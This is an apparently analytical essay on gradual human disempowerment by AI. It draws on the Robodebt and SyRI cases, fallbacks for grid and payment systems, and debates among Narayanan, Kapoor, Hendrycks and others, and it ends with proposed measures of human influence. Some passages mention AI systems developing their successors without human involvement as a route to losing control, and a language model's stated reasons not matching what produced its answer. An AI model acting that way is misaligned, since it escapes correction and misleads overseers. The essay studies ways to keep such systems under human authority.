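Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian programme, in full operation from 2016, that used conventional software to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and correctly reported no income, the software would credit her with 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits, and she had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches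 a year, but the software could send that many notices in a week.

Recipients, journalists and volunteers began collecting cases within months. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and other recipients could not rely on such rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

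By then the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the programme began, that averaging would need a change in the law. The commission also calculated that the programme had cost about 565 million dollars more than it brought in, although ministers had expected it to save billions.

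SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, was based on a law that took effect in 2014. Human rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued in March 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The judges did not have to decide whether its predictions were accurate. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed another law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

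In both Australia and the Netherlands, people outside the government forced the change, which took years. They succeeded because they had legal standards to invoke, organisations that paid for lawyers, and independent judges. Stopping was also easy in practice, because the Australian government could stop sending notices and the Dutch government could stop producing risk reports without interrupting anyone's benefits.

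### Stopping a grid controller or a payment system

A court could not safely order a grid operator to switch off its main controller immediately. It would have to set a deadline and rely on the operator to install a replacement while the power stayed on. It may also be harder to find someone to bring the case. Amato could show a judge a letter demanding money. A controller that made electricity slightly too expensive would cost millions of customers a few euros each, and most of them would not notice.

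Regulators can also control such companies by making a tested fallback a condition of the operator's licence, inspecting it and fining the operator if it fails. The fallback could be a simpler program instead of people. Suppose a learned model checks 10 million card payments a day for fraud. At one minute per payment, the company would need about 20,800 people working eight-hour shifts to replace it. It could instead keep an older program with a few hundred written rules, which would miss more fraud but let shops stay open.

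Hendrycks and colleagues compare future dependence on AI to dependence on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. A society can depend completely on a technology and still govern it, as regulators do by setting rules for electricity companies. But people would need a replacement ready before they tried to remove an AI system they depended on that much. Grid operators still use learned models mainly for forecasts and advice, so most could return to older methods fairly easily.

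### The case that people will keep authority

An AI system has no legal right to stay in use. Owners can replace it, courts can forbid its use, and voters can elect a government that restricts it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that legislatures already know how to hand decisions to bodies more expert than themselves. When the US Congress delegates a decision to a federal agency, it must give the agency a clear principle to follow. Courts then check whether the agency gave its reasons and considered the evidence, even if they cannot judge the technical answer.

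Legislatures and courts can also take power back. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year-old practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Caputo would apply similar limits to AI that helps regulate AI, and suggests leaving some matters, such as the most serious risk thresholds, to people. But courts require agencies to give their true reasons, and a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

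Slow adoption would give institutions time to respond. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after it becomes possible. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool missed about two thirds of cases in an outside test, but hundreds of hospitals were using it before that test. The example therefore also shows how quickly a weak system can spread when it comes with software that hospitals already own. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the same institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), arguing that even AI with general human-level abilities would not make a bureaucracy without people possible.

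Delegation can also give people more control over their own lives. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI can advise people who cannot afford a lawyer or reach a doctor, and can improve poor decisions. A borrower who is refused a loan and uses a chatbot to write a good appeal has gained influence over the bank. In Colorado, a risk score appears to have helped child protection workers make better choices while leaving the choices to them.

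### The missing quadrant and the replies to it

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. They think too few people do both. In their view, AI will keep improving quickly, but the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. They also think institutions provide stability and need serious reform.

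Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how trials could safely become quicker, instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent.

Their position contains a tension that matters for gradual disempowerment, because the slow approval process that holds back useful drugs also gives patients, doctors and officials a chance to object. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a consultant's reply that largely agrees with them, Neely (2026) acknowledges that organisations which redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept, but argues that doing nothing has effects too, because the tools arrive anyway and staff then use them according to old habits.

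Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics whose views he discusses, though he did not write his essay as a reply. He is broadly sympathetic to these sceptics, but says their best arguments give reasons to expect slower and smaller changes than enthusiasts predict, not changes in a different direction. If he is right, slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment and leave more time to prevent it, but would not rule it out.

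Narayanan expects people to stay in control even after AI does most tasks, because they will keep doing the work between tasks that is hard to specify, such as noticing that a project is solving the wrong problem. If AI did 95 per cent of a process instantly, the whole process would become at most 20 times as fast, because people would still need their usual time for the rest. Doing that work lets people supervise the AI, but it also slows the company down, so the company has a motive to stop having people do it.

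Narayanan accepts that this protection could fail if AI systems improved themselves from one version to the next without human involvement. He would rather regulate that process than limit computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues also single it out as a route to losing control, so the two camps agree on at least one thing to restrict. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

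### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, the share of popular culture that people create, and AI's role in courts, lawmaking and security services.

Most of these are hard to count. A company could report that people make all its lending decisions even if its officers accept every recommendation. An auditor could instead compare the recommendations with the final decisions. If officers changed 150 of 10,000 recommendations, the software in effect decided 98.5 per cent of the loans. That figure needs a baseline, because officers bound by a strict rule book may have had no more freedom before the software was introduced. Labour's share of income can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition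 between employers.

More specific observations would help to separate the two sides.

| Question | Would support gradual disempowerment | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Must rivals follow? | Firms that keep human review lose customers to firms that drop it | Both kinds of firm survive for years in the same market |
| Do skills disappear? | Staff do worse each year in drills without the software | Staff keep passing the drills |
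| Do institutions still serve people? | Governments that live on AI profits cut schooling or political rights | Voters win a larger share of AI profits even as they work less |
| Do people remain in the process? | AI systems develop their successors with no human decisions in between | People keep making the main choices after AI does nearly all the tasks |
| Can people reverse a handover? | A court finds a system unlawful but lets it run because nobody can replace it | Operators withdraw a large system within days and keep the service going |

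By the time evidence about political rights appears, people could already have lost some of the power they need to respond. Drills in which an organisation restores its service without the AI can give a much earlier warning. A grid operator or benefits agency could run one next month, and a regulator could publish how long each organisation took.
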